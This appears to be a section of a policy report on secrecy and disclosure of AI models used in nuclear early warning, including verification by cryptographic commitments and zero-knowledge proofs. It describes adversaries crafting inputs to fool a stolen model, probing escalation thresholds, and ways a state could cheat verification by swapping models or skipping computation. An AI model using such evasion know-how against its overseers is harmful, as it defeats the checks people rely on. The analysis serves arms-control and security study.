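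## Should the algorithm be kept secret anyway, or even shown to rivals?

A state that uses AI for nuclear warning or targeting can rely on the algorithm's secrecy alone, or it can design the whole system to stay secure even if the algorithm is stolen. In the second case, it can still either keep the algorithm secret or disclose it.

The best argument for relying on secrecy is that nobody knows how to build a model that a rival with a copy can't deceive. Models trained to resist attacks also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If theft is very unlikely, an accurate secret model may be safer than a less accurate one that is harder to deceive if stolen.

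The argument for designing against theft is that the owner cannot be sure whether a rival has a copy. Suppose an attempt to deceive an ordinary model works 5 per cent of the time without a copy and 90 per cent of the time with one. A system designed for theft cuts the 90 per cent to 15. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has a copy, the attempt works this often:

- **Relying on secrecy:** 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 90 = 30.5 per cent
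- **Designing for theft and keeping the algorithm secret:** 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 per cent
- **Designing for theft and disclosing the algorithm:** 15 per cent

If the chance of the algorithm being stolen were only 1 per cent, relying on secrecy would give 5.9 per cent and designing for theft would give 5.1 per cent. The extra mistakes made by a theft-resistant model could outweigh this 0.8-point advantage. But the risk of theft adds up over a system's life.

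Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system be secure without secrecy, but it does not require publication. The most direct way to apply it is to design for theft and still keep the algorithm secret. In the example, secrecy still nearly halves the risk, and losing it is not a disaster. The owner has to test the system as if the rival already had a copy, because otherwise nobody will know whether secrecy is its only protection.

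Disclosure nearly doubles the risk in this example, so it needs some benefit to justify it. Outsiders might find flaws that the owner missed, or a rival might feel safer.

### When openness helps the defender

The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under idealised assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, because it makes flaws easier for both to find. In practice, which side gains depends on how the real system departs from those assumptions.

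In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed that secrecy helps most against a first attack, and least when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder but not the ones who saw him fall in. A surprise attack that depends on fooling a warning system is a first attack, so secrecy helps more there than in most computer security.

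It also matters whether the owner can fix what outsiders find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2020 that the practice of publishing software flaws may not suit AI, because some weaknesses in AI systems have no quick fix. Retraining a model, for example, may leave it open to similar attacks.

The benefit of publishing an algorithm also depends on who looks for flaws in it. Cryptographers around the world tested the cipher that the United States adopted after its public competition, and many of them wanted a good cipher for their own use. Few outsiders would have that reason to improve another country's nuclear warning model. Its rivals would have the strongest motive to study it, and they would keep any flaws they found to themselves. A state could sensibly publish its method for authenticating satellite messages, which has a replaceable key, and still keep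 the weights of its warning model secret.

### Showing a rival what would alarm the system

Reassurance is the stronger reason to disclose. Geist and Lohn describe what they call radical transparency, in which a state gives its adversary a copy of the AI it uses for advice on escalation. They present this as a highly optimistic possibility. A rival planning a military exercise could run the plan through its copy to see whether the AI would mistake the exercise for preparations for war. If so, the rival could make the exercise smaller or announce it in advance.

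If the Soviet Union had shared VRYAN, the KGB's computer model, in 1984, American officials would have seen how close its score was to triggering a warning to Soviet leaders, and they might have postponed some exercises. They would also have learned which elements to influence if they wanted to frighten Moscow.

Geist and Lohn suggest that sharing an AI with a rival could make miscalculation nearly impossible if the AI is robust enough to withstand theft. That seems too strong. The rival could use its copy to see what the software advises, but a president could ignore the advice. The advice would also depend on intelligence that the rival cannot see. A military exercise that looks harmless on its own might look threatening when combined with a spy's report.

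### How far a rival can go

A rival with the algorithm could look for inputs that fool it. Even if nobody could fool the system, the rival could learn how much it can do without provoking a response. Geist and Lohn warn that the rival might act right up to the threshold for escalation.

Suppose the software gives one point for each warship that enters disputed waters, three for each flight over a border and five for each cyber attack on a military network. It advises a military response if a month's total reaches 10. A rival that knows this can send three flights over the border every month and stay at nine. The software scores every flight correctly, so better sensors or training would not help.

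The American strategist Thomas Schelling compared this tactic to that of a child whose parent has told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never finds a clear moment to object.

Uncertainty about the threshold can discourage such behaviour. Suppose the rival gains 1 for each point but loses 30 if it provokes a military response. If it knows the threshold is 10, it can safely gain 9. If it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, taking nine points has a 45 per cent chance of provoking a response. Its expected result is then 9 − 0.45 × 30 = −4.5, so doing nothing is better.

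Nuclear doctrine often uses uncertainty in this way. Britain says it is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons, and France does not define exactly which vital interests it would use them to defend. But a rival wrongly convinced that the threshold is 20 may go to 15 and bring on a conflict that neither side wanted. Disclosure would prevent that mistake.

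Software is harder to keep ambiguous than doctrine. A president can decline to answer a hypothetical question, but anyone with a copy of the program can test it on thousands of hypothetical scenarios in an afternoon.

One compromise is to disclose the model but keep the threshold secret and choose a new one at random each month. A secret threshold does little against a disguised attack, but it works better against provocation, because the rival can only lower its score by doing less. If the threshold is a random whole number from 1 to 20, a rival that scores three every month faces a 15 per cent chance of a response each month, and about an 86 per cent chance of at least one over a year. But in a month when the threshold is 1, the software would advise military action over a single warship. Leaders would almost certainly refuse, and the rival would know that.

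### Is the system on show the one in use?

A rival might also suspect that it has received a fake, perhaps a model much less likely to escalate than the one in the command post. Weapons inspectors can often settle such doubts by measuring something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Software has no comparable physical signature, and its owner can replace it in seconds.

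A cryptographic commitment can at least stop a state from changing its claim about which model it has. The state combines the weights with a long random number and gives the rival a short digital fingerprint of the result. Changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another model with the same one. The random number prevents the rival from testing whether the state uses a particular public model. If the state later reveals the weights and the random number, the rival can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches.

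The state can keep the weights secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ. The man hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If they repeat this 20 times, a friend who was only guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right every time. After 20 correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

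For a model, the statement to be proved is that the committed weights turn a particular input into a particular output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the software first writes the whole calculation as equations. The prover then commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them. A few challenges are enough because the software encodes the equations as polynomials, formulas such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier checks one point chosen at random from 2 billion, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of passing.

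### What the proofs cost and leave open

Verification takes seconds at most, but producing the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM took nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still described proofs for leading models as needing more research and development.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for committing to a large language model and proving that each response came from it. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Newer chips probably explain part of this 54-fold speedup.

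Producing a proof is still slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at about 71 to 93 times what the model normally takes to process the same text. If a model takes one second to assess a report, the proof takes more than a minute. That is too slow to accompany a missile alert, though a state could produce proofs afterwards or for a planned demonstration. Proofs are faster for smaller models. A system called zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server. A specialised model for classifying missile tracks could be smaller than GPT-2.

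FlashProve also proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Song notes that the version in service rounds its numbers differently and can give different answers to long texts or in close cases. Song's own method checks random samples of the real calculation, but at the default settings a cheat could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources. The default may be good enough for customers who worry that a company is secretly using a cheaper model, but a nuclear rival would want a much stricter check.

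A faster proof would not solve the main problem. As Song notes, the proof shows that someone possesses a valid calculation, but not which machine performed it. A state could commit to a calm model, prove all its answers and give its officers a different model. Special chips can quickly report what software they are running, but Xia and colleagues note that the user then has to trust the manufacturer. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other's chips, or to let the other install equipment in a nuclear command post.

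The proofs also hide the model's weights but not its behavior. Suppose a state lets its rival submit imaginary scenarios and returns each answer with a proof. If the alarm depends on whether the number of launchers leaving their bases exceeds some limit between 1 and 1,000, the rival can find the limit with ten questions, because each answer halves the range. It can then keep the number of launchers it moves just below that limit.

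Even a rival that knows which model is in use may not know whether that model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz say there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Showing only part of the system

A state can get some of the benefits of openness by letting a few trusted people examine the system. Vetted outside testers and experts from an ally that depends on the system's warnings can look for flaws in a copy that never leaves the owner's building. Giving the ally its own copy would create another place to steal it from. Testers and allies are much more likely than a rival to report the flaws they find.

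Inspectors from a rival state are a harder case. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The paper is about limits on training advanced AI, but the difficulty is the same for a warning system. Daley also suggests a panel trusted by both sides, which would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The two governments would still have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements, not technical ones. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

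States could also disclose what their AI does without revealing how it works. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the precautions they take. These reports would help an attacker far less than the weights would, but rivals could do little to check them. Kimball adds that the major nuclear states have not held sustained talks even on how each keeps humans in control.

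A state can sometimes prevent a false alarm without revealing anything about its software. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Norway had also given notice of the research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators.

Sharing warning data directly avoids that problem. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched data from the American warning system, in case the date change caused a computer fault. Later that year the two countries agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow to exchange such data, but it never opened.
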